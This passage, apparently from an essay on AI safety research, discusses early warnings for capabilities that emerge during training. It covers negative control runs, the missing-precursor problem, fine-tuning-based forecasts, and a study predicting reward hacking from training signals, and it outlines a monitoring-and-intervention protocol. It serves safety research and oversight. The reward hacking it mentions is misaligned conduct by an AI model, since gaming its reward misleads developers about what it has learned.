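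Negative runs are easier to produce in principle. A developer could remove the training data that a capability depends on, as Howe did with repeated text. Barez and colleagues describe Deep Ignorance, which filtered material related to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion weights. The models did not acquire the targeted knowledge. Models like these could serve as negative runs for an alarm about that knowledge, although each one requires a full training run. A set of negative runs would also need to include difficult cases, in which the precursor forms for some other reason.

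The lack of a known precursor is the hardest problem. Researchers found the previous-token head by studying trained models that already had induction heads. When no model has yet acquired a capability, researchers have no mechanism to study, and so no obvious way to work out what forms first.

Some forecasts avoid this problem because they don't rely on a precursor. According to Barez and colleagues, Snell and others (2024) fine-tuned small models on a task and measured how much earlier the ability then appeared. From this they could predict whether it would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much computation. Such a forecast across models of different sizes could inform a decision about whether to start a run, but it wouldn't give the step at which the ability will appear.

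Abahana and others (2026) predicted reward hacking during a later stage of training from signals such as how far the model had drifted from its starting point and how varied its outputs were. Their method scored 0.82, where guessing would score 0.5. This score measures how well the method ranks cases, so it doesn't show how many false alarms a developer would get at a given threshold.

Barez and colleagues also outline how a company might act on such warnings. It would decide in advance what range is acceptable for a measure, monitor the measure during training, intervene if it leaves that range, and test whether the intervention worked. Researchers have demonstrated some of these steps separately, but nobody has published a system that carries out all of them on a large model.
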